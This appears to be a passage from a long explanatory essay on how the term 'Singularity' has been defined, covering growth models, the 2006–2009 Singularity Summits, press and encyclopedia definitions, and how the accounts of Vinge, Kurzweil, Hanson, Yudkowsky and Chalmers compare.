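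Several recent models apply the same mathematics to software alone. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* starts from an equation in earlier work on automated AI research, dA/dt = A^(1−β)E^λ. A is the quality of software, E is research labour, λ measures how much extra researchers help, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If AI does all the research, E is proportional to A, and dA/dt becomes proportional to A^(1+λ−β). Growth is hyperbolic if λ is greater than β, exponential if they are equal, and slower than exponential if λ is smaller.

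This reduces the dispute about Good's loop to two numbers, λ and β, and the predicted date depends heavily on the difference between them. If software is improving by 50% a year when AI takes over the research, and λ exceeds β by 0.2, the formula reaches infinity in ten years. If λ exceeds β by only 0.05, it takes forty. The researchers who proposed the model treat the infinite date as the point where it breaks down, much as Johansen and Sornette do. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* adds chance to the equation to find out how uncertain the date is and how early an observer could distinguish acceleration from steady growth.

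*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) criticises models of this type for measuring research in a single unit, which hides the difference between doing the same tasks more efficiently and becoming able to do new ones. It cites a model by Cunningham and Shetty in which AI picks apples up to a certain height. A million extra pickers clear the lower branches sooner, but none of them can reach the top. The same problem could arise in Hanson's economy if the machines that firms copy are good at most tasks but not all, since copying adds workers without expanding the range of tasks they can do.

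The remaining tasks could then limit the growth of the whole economy. According to the literature review in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), Jones and Tonetti allow AI to automate the production of both goods and ideas, and still find that growth is slow to rise, because the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1 and human labour improves slowly. Jones reaches a similar conclusion from what he calls "weak links". But the review also describes a 2026 model of a network of innovations in which a growth singularity can occur despite bottlenecks if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. In that model, even a low elasticity like the one Nordhaus found would not rule out a singularity, so economists would also have to measure how quickly the number of tasks that only people can do is shrinking.

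## How the word was used in public and in universities around 2007

Most of the people who made the word familiar between 2000 and 2010 organised conferences, wrote news stories and argued on blogs. Unlike an economist who wants to test for a singularity, they did not have to define it first, and they often gave several definitions at once or none.

### The Singularity Summits

The main public venue for the word was the Singularity Summit, a yearly conference. According to MIRI's *Singularity Summit*, the Singularity Institute founded it in 2006 with Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel. The first summit was free to attend and took place at Stanford University on 13 May 2006. Yudkowsky (2006) forwarded the press release to an email list in *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*, while michaelroyames (2006) posted a listing that explained the word differently in *Singularity Summit at Stanford*.

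Two bloggers copied passages from the 2007 Summit's website, one in *Singularity Summit 2007* (2007) and the other in *Singularity Summit in San Francisco 8,9 September 2007* (2007). In *Singing the Singularity*, Mike Treder (2009) of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think tank, quoted the organisers' wording for 2009 alongside two other definitions.

| Year | Where the wording appeared | What the Singularity is |
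|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Press release, organisers | "a hypothesized creation of superintelligence as technology accelerates over the coming decades" |
| 2006 | Press release, Kurzweil | a future period of change so fast and deep that it transforms human life for good |
| 2006 | Event listing | a point past which "present models of the future cease to give reliable or accurate answers" |
| 2007 | Website, introduction | the possibility that science moves humanity "beyond its boundary of intelligence" |
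| 2007 | Website, overview page | Kurzweil's epoch, which changes the ideas that give meaning to people's lives |
| 2009 | Organisers' description | "an 'event horizon' in the predictability of human technological development" |

The Institute defined the Singularity as the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence. In the 2006 listing and the 2009 description, the Singularity is instead the failure of prediction that this creation causes. Readers who knew the Institute's stricter definition could take this as a remark about consequences, but those who knew only the listing would conclude that a superintelligence whose effects people could foresee was not a Singularity.

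The first Summit's speakers didn't share a meaning either, judging by the questions the press release listed for them. Kurzweil was to ask whether the Singularity would have a soft (gradual) or hard (rapid) takeoff. The nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler was to ask whether manufacturing systems that build better manufacturing systems would make change accelerate, which doesn't require minds greater than human ones. Yudkowsky was to ask how to shape "the intelligence explosion", which was Good's phrase, rather than "the Singularity".

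### The meeting of September 2007

The second Summit ran for two days at the Palace of Fine Arts in San Francisco. *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?* (Bailey, 2007) gives an audience of about 600. *The Singularity Summit 2007* (Omohundro, 2007), written by one of the speakers, gives about 1,000, with more than 40 media outlets. A newspaper preview reprinted in *Public meeting will re-examine future of artificial intelligence* (Chess Daily News) had expected more than 700.

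*The Singularity Summit 2007, September 8th-9th, San Francisco, CA* (Emerson, 2007), a news release sent out by the Institute's director, never explains the word "Singularity". Its questions are all about advanced AI: how far off self-improving AI is, what the dangers are and how people should prepare. In the release, Thiel complained that "AI" means many different things and that people have misused it a great deal, but nobody made the same complaint about "Singularity", which had become the title of a meeting about the future of AI.

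Yudkowsky, a cofounder of the Institute, tried to separate the word's meanings when he spoke to a large audience in 2007. According to Bailey, he described three schools of thought: the event horizon school, which came from Vinge; the accelerationists, of whom Kurzweil was the best known; and the intelligence explosion school, which went back to Good. He concluded that "they don't imply each other or require each other, but they support each other".

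The distinction was hard to maintain even within one report of the talk. Bailey wrote that in Kurzweil's account accelerating information technology would "spark" the Singularity, which makes acceleration its cause, but Kurzweil defined the Singularity as the period of very fast change itself. Bailey also dated Vinge's idea to the 1970s, about a decade earlier than Vinge did.

Peter Norvig, the director of research at Google, questioned only the accelerationist claim. He pointed out that world output had grown at a steady 1.6% a year over the past century and that life expectancy had also risen without accelerating. (The 1.6% figure fits output per person, since total output grew roughly twice as fast.) But he also gave an example of technology advancing faster than expected. In a 1986 novel set 1,500 years in the future, Arthur C. Clarke imagined a library of a few billion pages that one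 user at a time could search in tens of seconds. Twenty years later, Google stored tens of billions of pages and answered tens of thousands of users in tenths of a second.

Kurzweil replied that he was generally talking about information technology. He added that output figures miss improvements in quality. For example, an Apple II cost $2,275 in 1977, about $7,800 in 2007 dollars, while a new and far more capable iMac cost $1,149. His point about quality is fair, but his focus on information technology fits awkwardly with his definition, which is about the transformation of human life and not only of computers.

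An audience member reported in a second blog post titled *Singularity Summit 2007* (2007) that there was no consensus on when a singularity would happen, whether it would be good or whether it would happen at all, and no agreed definition of one. The attendee thought the point of the meeting was to define it.

### From a conference to a school

Later Summits covered more ground. By the fourth, in New York in October 2009, the topics were so varied that the only subject they shared was the future in general. The Singularity Institute's *The Singularity Summit* (2009) described it as a conference on "increasing intelligence and accelerating change". The planned talks included Chalmers on uploading minds to computers, Aubrey de Grey on the ethics of extending human life and the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber on the mathematics of beauty. Forbes (2009) reported that two hedge fund managers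 had flown in from London because they considered the Singularity vital to long-term investment.

By then the word was also in the name of a school, Singularity University, which Kurzweil had co-founded and which Google and NASA backed. In the school's name, "singularity" had come to mean little more than powerful new technology. When Singularity University (2012) announced that it had bought the Summit from the Institute, it said it had been founded to provide "the tools and thinking necessary to solve humanity's greatest challenges". A course on cheap water filters would serve that goal, which doesn't involve a superhuman mind, a limit to prediction or a break in history.

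### How journalists explained it

Reporters had a sentence or two to define the word, and they usually compared the Singularity to a black hole. Associated Press' *Techies Ponder Computers Smarter Than Us* (2007) first describes a point in the centre of a black hole where the laws of physics stop making sense. It then says that, "in a similar way", information technology is hurtling towards a point where machines become smarter than their makers. The similarity is not obvious until the next sentence, which says how hard it is to conceive what would happen to human beings. An editor gave the same story a different tone in China Daily's *Fear the machine* (2007).

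A year earlier, the San Francisco Chronicle had used the other part of the black hole, its horizon. Its preview of the Stanford meeting, which the Center for Genetics and Society reposted, said the word "suggests a horizon beyond which we can't see". The reporter then described an intelligence that improves its own programming until nobody can predict what it might do. This is a better short explanation than the wire story's because it shows how Good's loop might lead to Vinge's limit.

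Academics writing for the public made the same connection. BJK argued in *What about the Singularity?* (2006), on a university computer science site, that nobody can imagine limits on what a machine of human-level intelligence might accomplish with enough time. The machine might destroy humanity, deliberately or by accident, or people might return on Monday and find the machine gone. BJK gave this inability to imagine limits as the reason for the name.

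People also applied the word to older texts. *Smarter-than-Human Intelligence & The Singularity Summit* (2007), on Slashdot, a discussion site for programmers, presented Good's passage on the ultraintelligent machine as a more daunting description of "the concept of the Singularity", a term Good never used. A reporter for TechNewsWorld, covering an IBM researcher's hope of simulating a human brain by 2018, wrote that this would be "not exactly the singularity" but a step towards it. That reporter apparently wanted a machine that could make itself smarter, while Hanson would have regarded cheap copies of a working simulated brain as enough.

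### Dictionaries and encyclopedias

The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction defines the Singularity as "the point at which technological innovation radically transforms society", especially when artificial general intelligence outpaces human intelligence. It also explains the term as the transition to posthumanity. The entry last changed in 2023, so its definition is poor evidence of usage around 2007, but its dated quotations are much better evidence.

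The quotations suggest that the word's meaning started to drift early. In the magazine *Analog* in 1989, Marc Stiegler had someone explain Singularity as a time when technology changes so fast that the effort to keep up overwhelms people. The passage credits the idea to Vinge but does not mention greater-than-human minds. Some people therefore already associated the word with the pace of change sixteen years before Kurzweil published *The Singularity Is Near*.

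In 1996 the novelist Ken MacLeod wrote of a day when people would "control the Singularity" as they had learned to control fire and lightning. He was treating it as a force of nature, dangerous but manageable. If Vinge was right that the event lies beyond human understanding, people could hardly control it that way.

The SF Encyclopedia's entry, updated in 2023, combines acceleration and unpredictability. It describes a time when technology, from computers to drugs that improve the mind, accelerates "off the map". It also mentions a suggestion that some version of the Singularity has already happened, since people in earlier cultures could not have predicted a life full of phones and networks. The IEET's encyclopedia combined even more ideas. Its definition, as Treder quoted it in 2009, is "a theorized future point of discontinuity" at which events accelerate so much that unenhanced people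 can neither predict nor understand them. Treder explained that people usually assumed an intelligence explosion would be the cause.

A definition of this kind is stricter than any of its parts, although it may look like a compromise. Fast, continuous change would not satisfy it, and neither would a sudden change that people could understand. The word "unenhanced" adds Kurzweil's qualification that people who merge with their technology might keep up.

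### IEEE Spectrum's special report

The engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum devoted most of its June 2008 issue to the Singularity, which included Hanson's article discussed in the last section. Glenn Zorpette introduced the issue in *Waiting for the Rapture*. The editors had invited articles from half a dozen people with relevant achievements, most of whom had not publicly accepted or rejected the idea.

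Zorpette's account uses all four main meanings in a few sentences. In it, the Singularity begins shortly after engineers build a computer with greater-than-human intelligence. Such machines then design still smarter ones, each generation taking weeks or days, and this abundance of cheap intelligence sets off explosive economic growth. At that point people are past the "event horizon" and cannot know what lies beyond. The account is coherent, but any one stage could fail to happen even if the others did, and Zorpette doesn't say how many must happen for the name to apply.

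He then set out to refute the belief that people alive at the time could upload their minds to computers and so escape death, though he acknowledged that some versions of the Singularity "dispense with the life-everlasting stuff". He was wrong that a conscious machine is central to every version. Hanson's economy needs workers that can do human jobs, whether or not they feel anything, and a machine could improve its own design without being conscious. Vinge's phrase about computers that "wake up" may have encouraged the idea that consciousness is essential.

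The roboticist Rodney Brooks accepted the word but used it for a gradual change. In Andy Ross's edited version of the report, Brooks expected machines to become more intelligent with each generation while people filled their bodies with devices, which would make the singularity a period rather than an event. He foresaw no takeover, because by then there would be no purely biological "us" to displace. He also suggested that the singularity might happen without anyone noticing. Vinge partly agreed in the closing article. He thought that if humanity and its networks together amounted to a superhuman being, people could still argue afterwards about whether the singularity had occurred.

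The magazine also asked well-known figures in technology and science for their opinions. The table paraphrases nine of them.

| Respondent | What the word seems to mean | Opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Jeff Hawkins, founder of Palm Computing | Machines design machines, and intelligence rises exponentially in a short time | It will never happen, though machines will become more intelligent than people, perhaps quickly |
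| John Casti, systems researcher | *Homo sapiens* stops being the dominant species | The idea is sound, and only the timing is in question |
| Douglas Hofstadter, cognitive scientist | The highest sentient beings on Earth are no longer human | Possible, but doubtful within a couple of centuries |
| Gordon Bell, computer designer | Computers hold all human knowledge and solve problems better than people | He broadly supports it, but has trouble seeing the steps |
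| Jim Fruchterman, social entrepreneur | A major shift in the rate of technological change | Plausible |
| Esther Dyson, investor | A change that comes from biology, not machines | This is the one that interests her |
| T. J. Rodgers, chip executive | Something other than exponential progress | He does not believe in it, but expects people to become freer, better educated and smarter at an exponential rate |
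| Gordon Moore, cofounder of Intel | Machines match people in everything, including physical skill | Unlikely, at least for a long time |
| Steven Pinker, psychologist | A result of sheer processing power | There is no reason at all to believe in it |

These answers can't be meaningfully counted as votes for and against the Singularity. Hawkins rejected it but predicted machines more intelligent than people, which would be a Singularity by the Singularity Institute's definition. Rodgers also rejected it, but his forecast of exponential improvement was fairly close to Kurzweil's. Casti sounded like a supporter and Hofstadter like a sceptic, yet they described nearly the same event, and Hofstadter mainly doubted that it would come soon. Of the nine, only Hawkins objected to the word itself. He thought it belonged to states in which some quantity becomes infinite, and he argued that real growth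 always runs into limits of matter, energy and time.

### Philosophers and computer scientists

There was a little scholarly discussion in these years. The journal *Artificial Intelligence* published Drew McDermott's critique of Kurzweil in 2006 and Ben Goertzel's reply in 2007, and the main American AI association convened a panel on the long-term future of the field in 2008 and 2009. The computer scientist Amnon Eden gives the clearest account of how the word itself hindered scholarly discussion. He organised sessions on the subject at a European conference on computing and philosophy, in Barcelona in July 2009 and Munich in October 2010.

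In *The Singularity Controversy*, Eden (2016) explains that by 2009 he and his colleagues knew of many valid criticisms but could not tell what the critics were criticising. Accounts of the Singularity differed on its causes, consequences and date, on whether the superior minds would be machines or altered people, on whether it was an event or a period, and on whether it had happened before. The group's main conclusion was that a proper debate had yet to take place, so in 2010 they invited authors with opposing views to write for a single volume, which appeared in 2013 with a short rebuttal after each essay.

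Eden eventually concluded that every careful account includes acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. He lists Kurzweil's and Hanson's accounts among the careful ones, but only Kurzweil's fits. Kurzweil denies any mathematical discontinuity, but Eden uses the word loosely to mean a turning point in history that may take decades, and Kurzweil's account includes that. Hanson's jump needs only copies of ordinary minds, and no similarly loose reading of "superintelligence" covers emulated workers who are no cleverer than the people who were scanned.

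He is more convincing about a second ambiguity. "The Singularity" can mean artificial superintelligence, which people usually discuss as a threat, or humans enhancing themselves, which they usually discuss as salvation. A newspaper reader could easily mix the two up and conclude that the same people both feared and longed for the same thing. But the split between fear and hope is less clear than he suggests. Vinge (2010), in *The Technological Singularity*, told a conference on applied AI that sudden, extreme intelligence amplification would not be especially safe, because humans are "naturally bloody-minded".

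### The word as the name of a faith

People were making fun of the word by 1994, when a contributor to the magazine *Science Fiction Eye* described talk of the Singularity as the symptom of an illness whose sufferers thought it pointless to work in "doomed" industries such as genetic engineering. A longer-lasting joke compared the Singularity to the Rapture, when some evangelical Christians believe God will lift the faithful into heaven. A character in MacLeod's *The Cassini Division* (1998), quoted in the SF Encyclopedia, speaks of "the Rapture for nerds". By 2008 Zorpette was repeating the joke about geeks, and the science journalist John Horgan repeated it about nerds in the same issue.

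Ross's account of Horgan's supporting argument runs roughly as follows. A brain may have a quadrillion connections between its neurons. If each handles ten signals a second, the brain performs about 10^16 operations a second, and supercomputers would pass that within a decade. But intelligence also needs software, and nobody knows how the brain encodes even a memory. Some neuroscientists look for the code in the timing of signals, others in groups of neurons that fire together or compete, and Christof Koch suspects that no universal principle exists. Until somebody deciphers the code, nobody can copy a mind into a computer or load skills into a brain. People who confidently expect this within a few decades must therefore be basing their confidence on something other than neuroscience.

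This is a strong argument against uploading and brain implants on Kurzweil's timetable. It is a much weaker argument against the possibility of machines reaching human ability by other means, and AI has become far more capable since 2008 without anybody deciphering the neural code. Vinge made a related point in the same issue, in reply to Brooks's suggestion that the brain may not be computing at all. Vinge accepted that this could stop the project, but he thought the research that might lead to a singularity covers much more than formal computation.

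The philosopher Alfred Nordmann criticized the extrapolations behind predictions of the Singularity. Vinge largely agreed, saying that anyone who turns a trend into an outright forecast invites embarrassment. He claimed only that two trends made the Singularity a real possibility: the tendency of life to become more complex, and the improvement of computer hardware, which would continue as long as people wanted better hardware and programmers could exploit it. Nordmann's objection is therefore stronger against a forecast with a specific date, such as Kurzweil's, than against Vinge's claim.

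In *The Progressive Apocalypse and Other Futurismic Delights* (2007), the novelist Cory Doctorow, who had spoken at the first Summit, considers where the idea of the Singularity comes from. He starts from psychological work which holds that people fill in the uncertain parts of the future with the present. He argues that people who feel the world is always getting worse expect it to end in an apocalypse, and that people who believe in progress need an endpoint too. For them, the Singularity is "the progressive apocalypse", the point at which so much has improved that nothing is left to improve.

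Progress might slow down or carry on without reaching an endpoint, although the idea of one is elegant. Doctorow also describes Vinge's Singularity as the point when people can upload their minds and run many copies of themselves, but Vinge's criterion was greater-than-human intelligence, however people achieve it. David Harmon, a reader, pointed out in a comment on the column that the original claim was only that people cannot predict society past a certain level of technology.

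Another reader, Damien Broderick, whose 1997 book *The Spike* was an early popular treatment of the subject, replied that the Singularity is "not a religious vision" but a metaphor from science, drawn from the upward curve of an exponential graph. That is a poor choice of graph, since an exponential has no singularity. His other remarks support Doctorow's view more than they undermine it. He allowed that some of the dead might return if they had frozen their heads, and that the living might enter "a remarkable new kingdom", though he insisted that nobody expects to meet Jesus there.

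In *Still More on Superlativity* (2007), the critic Dale Carrico objects to "Superlative" talk, which treats technology as a force that acts by itself and gives it a sublime significance. He says such talk borrows religious images, meets religious needs and arouses irrational passions. He argues that it does harm now, even if the forecasts are true. People who argue about a distant superintelligence pay less attention to the social and political struggles that decide how technology develops, and they encourage everyone else to leave those decisions to a few experts. He thinks technical debate about feasibility doesn't help, and compares it to monks' technical debate about the number of angels on a pin.

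Nick Tarleton, whose comments had prompted the post, answered that "there are no technologies that merit literally religious treatment", but that treating a technology religiously doesn't make it less feasible. He is right about feasibility, because whether a small group could build an AI powerful enough to give it an advantage over the rest of the world is largely a technical question, which nobody can answer by studying the psychology of the people who ask it. But his view that social forces matter less depended on small groups being able to build such an AI with modest resources. The most capable AI systems have since come from companies that spend many billions of dollars, attract regulators' attention and depend on public tolerance, which seems closer to Carrico's view.

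Treder's complaint in 2009 was narrower. He found it imprudent to call such an uncertain event desirable, and he compared people who want to hasten it with Christian millenarians, who expect a perfect age to follow a great upheaval. He worried that people might neglect poverty and climate change today if they expected a superintelligence to deal with them soon. Yet he thought it reasonable to expect an "intelligence-driven discontinuity", probably before 2100. That is very like the Singularity, so his objection was to a set of attitudes towards it. One commenter replied that Treder had taken his definition of those attitudes from a declaration Yudkowsky wrote as a teenager and had since disowned, and that nobody who respected the Institute assumed a good outcome. That reply works for the Institute, whose purpose was to prevent a bad outcome, although a belief can resemble a religious faith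 even if it allows for a bad outcome.

Vinge had been asked so often whether the Singularity was just a religious apocalypse in disguise that in a 2010 talk he warned other speakers to expect the question from journalists and friends. He answered that the resemblance depends on the scenario. If tiny networked processors in ordinary objects gave rise to a superhuman intelligence, which he called Digital Gaia, the nearest religion would be animism, the belief that natural things have spirits. He saw religious analogies "in all directions", because technology had begun to bear on the deepest questions about the mind. His answer undermines the claim that the concept is specifically Christian or apocalyptic, but it doesn't explain why particular people find the concept convincing, which was what Horgan and Carrico were asking.

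### Who used which meaning

People who explained the word to newcomers, including conference organisers in 2006 and 2009 and reporters, mostly used Vinge's limit to prediction, often comparing it to a black hole. They then usually talked about machines smarter than people, and at the 2007 Summit about how to build such machines and keep them friendly. These topics were closer to Good's subject than to Vinge's limit.

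Kurzweil's definition was the one most widely quoted word for word, appearing in the publicity for the first two Summits and again in Treder's article. A commenter on that article guessed that about ten thousand times as many people had become fans of the Singularity through Kurzweil's books as through the Institute's discussions. The number is rhetorical, but Kurzweil's larger audience explains why critics kept attacking uploaded minds and endless life when the Institute's supporters thought of themselves as worrying about AI. In April 2011 a writer for the New Yorker, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, credited Kurzweil with the term but defined it differently from him, as the moment when artificial intelligence becomes at least as strong as humankind. Kurzweil expected the Singularity sixteen years after that moment.

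Hanson's meaning rarely appeared outside his own writing. Norvig used economic growth to question acceleration in general, and Zorpette mentioned it as one stage of a longer story. Fruchterman came close by describing a shift in the rate of technological change, but he didn't mention the economy. None of them described farming or industry as an earlier singularity. Nearly everyone except Hanson used the word for something that had never happened before.

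## Where the definitions give different answers

Hanson counts farming as a singularity and Vinge doesn't. They might disagree about history, or they might be using one word for two things. To find out which, you can check whether the definitions contradict each other, then apply them to the same events and compare the results.

### Core claims and strong claims

In September 2007, the month of the second Summit, Yudkowsky wrote up his three schools for the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), then called the Singularity Institute. He gave each school a core claim and a strong claim.

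| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much is coming | Change follows smooth curves, so people can forecast fairly precisely when AI and other technologies will arrive |
| Event horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and the future will then differ in kind from the past | Predicting a superhuman mind takes a mind at least as smart, so the future after that point is completely unpredictable |
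| Intelligence explosion | Minds that improve minds close a feedback loop | Each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, and intelligence surges to superhuman levels before it meets physical limits |

The core claims fit together well. If technology speeds its own development, machines or implants that improve on human intelligence will arrive sooner. Those improved minds can then design still better ones, and a world shaped by them will probably be stranger than one that only has better gadgets. But someone can accept only some of these claims, for example by believing that change accelerates while doubting that anything will ever outthink people.

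The strong claims do conflict. Yudkowsky's example is a forecast for 2099 that extends Moore's law. Suppose someone in 2007 assumes that the number of components on a chip doubles every two years. That gives 46 doublings by 2099, or about 70 trillion times as many components. But suppose that machines take over chip design in 2050, and that each doubling requires two years of work from the designers. If the machines run on the chips they design, and each doubling makes them think twice as fast, they finish the first doubling in two years, the next in one year and the next in six months. The smooth trend allows two doublings between 2050 and 2054, while the machines could complete any number in that time, up to the limits of physics.

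The intelligence explosion school expects progress to run at the speed of transistors once machines do the thinking, which Chalmers calls a speed explosion. A forecast for 2099 that leaves this out contradicts that school. The event horizon school would also reject the forecast, but because superhuman designers might build something quite unlike a chip.

Those two schools also conflict with each other, though Yudkowsky doesn't spell out how. The claim that intelligence will surge to superhuman levels is a prediction about the period after superhuman minds appear, and the strong event horizon claim rules out such predictions. The event horizon claim seems the one to give up. Yudkowsky illustrates it by saying that you would have to play chess as well as Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion in 1997, to know where it would move. But a beginner who can't predict any of its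 moves can still predict that he will lose. If the event horizon school claimed only that people can't foresee the details, most of the conflict would disappear.

Yudkowsky found it "very annoying" when people mashed the schools together into "Singularity paste", but his schools are better for classifying claims than writers, because some writers fit more than one. Danaylov (2012), in *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity*, objects that Vinge belongs as much to the intelligence explosion school as to the event horizon school. Sandberg also reads Vinge's 1993 argument about minds that run "what if" trials faster as a restatement of Good's. Kurzweil's account includes Good's loop too.

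### Nine meanings, or three

Yudkowsky thought a school needs an argument, with premises and a conclusion, not just a definition. His example of a bare definition came from an old Extropian FAQ, which defined the Singularity as the time when technology develops fastest, just before it starts to slow down. He asked what made that moment interesting, apart from its definition. Sandberg was less strict and included that definition among the nine meanings he found in the literature.

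| Type | Meaning | What happens | Some of its proponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it | Kurzweil, John Smart |
| B | Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the development of the next | Gary Flake |
| C | Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems make themselves smarter still | Good, Yudkowsky |
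| D | Emergence of superintelligence | Somebody creates a smarter-than-human mind | Singularity Institute |
| E | Prediction horizon | Rapid change or superhuman minds make the future impossible to predict | Vinge |
| F | Phase transition | Life or society shifts to a new form of organisation | Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, Valentin Turchin |
| G | Complexity disaster | A more connected world brings bigger payoffs but becomes unstable, until a crisis | Didier Sornette, Geoffrey West |
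| H | Inflexion point | Growth stops speeding up and starts slowing down | The Extropians' list, Modis |
| I | Infinite progress | The rate of progress reaches infinity at a finite date | Few, if any |

Several of these definitions could describe the same event. A machine that improves itself (C) might become a superintelligence (D) and make the future unpredictable (E). Others are largely unrelated. For instance, if the Singularity is an inflexion point, it may already have happened. Sandberg cites D. J. LePoire, who fitted S-curves to the history of physics and put the midpoint at 1925.

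The complexity disaster is almost the opposite of what Kurzweil looks forward to, because people have to keep avoiding it. West and his colleagues found that a city's wealth and innovation rise more than in proportion to its population. In their model, such a city would reach infinite size at a finite date, but it runs short of resources first and collapses unless an innovation lifts the limits. Each innovation delays the collapse for less time than the one before.

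Sandberg adds that a singularity may happen to one machine or small group, or to the whole economy, and that it may unfold on the timescale of computers or of history. He also finds confusion about whether what matters is that it is an event, that it is unique, or that it belongs to a long trend. He classes Hanson's sequence of growth modes under definitions A, F and H, and notes that no other model he reviews has several singularities in the past.

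Chalmers distinguishes three senses of "singularity". In the loose sense, it is ever faster technological change that leads to unpredictable consequences. In the moderate sense, which he considers the core one and always uses himself, it is Good's intelligence explosion. In the very strict sense, speed and intelligence both go to infinity, as they would if each generation of machines were smarter than the last and took half as long to build.

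Who counts as a believer depends partly on the definition. In his reply to 26 commentaries on his article, Chalmers puts Kurzweil among the four who wholeheartedly think a singularity is likely, and Hanson among three mild sceptics. Yet Hanson had written in IEEE Spectrum in 2008 that another singularity was "perhaps just around the corner". The two accounts can be consistent, because Hanson expected a jump in economic growth and Chalmers was asking about an explosion of intelligence.

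### Two invented cases

Two invented cases separate the four main views more sharply. Neither is a forecast.

In the case of the copied workers, companies build machines that can do any job about as well as a competent person, and copy them by the million. World output starts to double every six months. No mind, human or machine, exceeds the best human minds.

In one hypothetical case, a laboratory builds a mind that far surpasses the best human minds in every field, but for twenty years the economy grows at its usual rate and people live much as they did before. The machine might need the output of several power stations, or its owners might use it only for one problem in pure mathematics.

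| View | Are the copied workers a Singularity? | Is the quiet genius a Singularity? |
|---|---|---|
| Vinge | No, because no mind surpasses the human level | Yes by its cause, no by its effects |
| Kurzweil | Yes by his best-known definition | No, or not yet |
| Singularity Institute | No | Yes, from the day the mind exists |
| Hanson | Yes | No |

Hanson's definition is the easiest to apply. He estimates that economic output now doubles about every 15 years, so doubling every six months would mean growth thirty times as fast. That is a smaller jump than farming or industry brought, but output would still rise about a millionfold in ten years. His forecast doesn't require machines cleverer than people, so the copied workers qualify. The quiet genius doesn't change the growth rate, so by his definition the Singularity has not happened yet in that case.

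The Institute would give the opposite answer in both cases, since its definition requires only one smarter-than-human mind. It expected such a mind to make the future unlike the past. Twenty uneventful years would be evidence against that expectation, but they wouldn't change the Institute's answer.

Kurzweil's best-known definition asks for technological change so fast and deep that it permanently transforms human life. The copied workers would surely bring that, although output could in principle double through copying alone, without much new technology. His numerical criterion, that the computing power built each year reach a billion times that of all human brains, gives a later date. If the machines built in the first year match all human brains, and the amount built each year then doubles every six months along with the economy, reaching that level takes thirty doublings, or fifteen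 years. The quiet genius partly fits his forecast, because he has always expected machines to reach human level well before the Singularity. But he would expect technology to keep accelerating in the meantime, and in this case it doesn't.

Vinge's definition is the hardest to apply. He might dispute the description of the copied workers, because one of his four routes to superhuman intelligence was a large network that "wakes up", and a company of a million closely linked workers could be such a network. If it isn't, the copied workers are not a Singularity by his definition. The quiet genius case includes the cause he thought essential, but people's models of the future keep working for twenty years. If unpredictability is only a consequence he expected, which seemed the better reading earlier, then this case is a Singularity and Vinge was wrong about its effects.

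By Chalmers's core sense, neither case qualifies. The copied workers don't make anything smarter, and Chalmers says in his reply that greater-than-human intelligence alone "falls short of a full singularity". The quiet genius would have to start a chain of ever smarter successors. (Twenty idle years would not refute his argument, since he allows decades for that step.)

Smart tried to avoid such choices with an either/or definition, which Danaylov quotes. In it, technology becomes self-developing, surpasses human minds, or improves itself almost instantaneously, and if only one of these happens at first, the others soon follow. The quiet genius meets one condition, but the others don't follow. Because Smart's definition includes the forecast that they will, it gives no clear answer when that forecast is wrong.

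The Institute and Hanson could therefore agree on every fact in both cases and still disagree about whether the Singularity had happened, which is good evidence that they mean different things by the word. The cases may be artificial, because if superhuman minds always bring explosive growth, and nothing else does, both definitions apply to the same event in practice. Whether the two go together is a large part of what people are arguing about, and using a single word for both makes it easy to assume that they do.

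### Infinity, minds and society

None of the four views requires anything to become infinite, though Chalmers says he was once fascinated by the thought that all of human history might converge to a single point and took this to be crucial to the singularity. He was "a little disappointed" that later discussions made less of it.

Measurements could hardly settle whether growth will become infinite at a finite date. Sandberg illustrates the problem with two equations from the roboticist Hans Moravec. Let X be the world's knowledge, starting at 1. If dX/dt = (1 + log X)X, the solution is X = exp(e^t − 1), which grows very fast but is finite at every date. If the logarithm is squared, so that dX/dt = (1 + log²X)X, the solution is X = exp(tan t), which becomes infinite when t reaches about 1.57. At t = 1, the first curve is still ahead, at 5.6 against 4.7. The second overtakes it only after about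 70% of the time to infinity has passed. By t = 1.5, the first has reached 33 and the second 1.3 million.

Physics provides better evidence than curve-fitting. Sandberg cites a theoretical limit of about 10^43 bits on the information a one-metre, one-kilogram system can hold, which is very high but finite. In a discussion with Moravec and Vinge, Kurzweil tentatively ruled out the faster kind of growth because infinite information seemed unlikely to him.

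Vinge and the Institute hold that a Singularity requires minds that exceed human ones, and Hanson disagrees. Kurzweil is closer to Hanson than he first appears, because his billionfold figure for 2045 measures the total amount of machine intelligence, not how clever any one machine is. To find out whether a machine exceeds human minds, researchers would have to test it against the best people in many fields and separate better thinking from more thinking. One way is to give a large team of experts years to work on a problem that the machine solved in an hour. If the team solves it too, the machine may only be faster, but if no team ever does, however long it takes, that would suggest a mind of a higher level.

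Sandberg points out that historical data on economic growth probably can't provide evidence for or against an intelligence explosion or a prediction horizon, because those claims don't depend on a process that was under way in the past. He also found a "notable lack of models" of how an intelligence explosion could occur, and thought this might be the most important gap in the field.

The views also differ on whether the change must be in society. Hanson and Kurzweil say it must, so for them no laboratory result could be enough. They would look for evidence in the growth rate of the world economy or the speed at which ordinary life changes. For the Institute, a laboratory result could be enough if it produced a superhuman mind. If world output grew by 40% next year, Hanson would have striking evidence for a new growth mode, but the Institute would still have to check whether a superhuman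 mind was behind it.

Some evidence bears on one kind of singularity and not on others. In his 2010 paper, Sandberg argued that cheap copies of skilled minds lead to very fast growth, so progress towards AI or brain emulation would be evidence for or against type A singularities. In *Models of a Singularity (extended abstract)*, Sandberg (2011) wrote that the same progress might be evidence for or against "technological singularities", without specifying type A. The 2010 claim is safer, because the copied workers would confirm that skilled minds can be cheap to copy but would provide almost no evidence about whether an intelligence explosion is possible.

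### Years or hours

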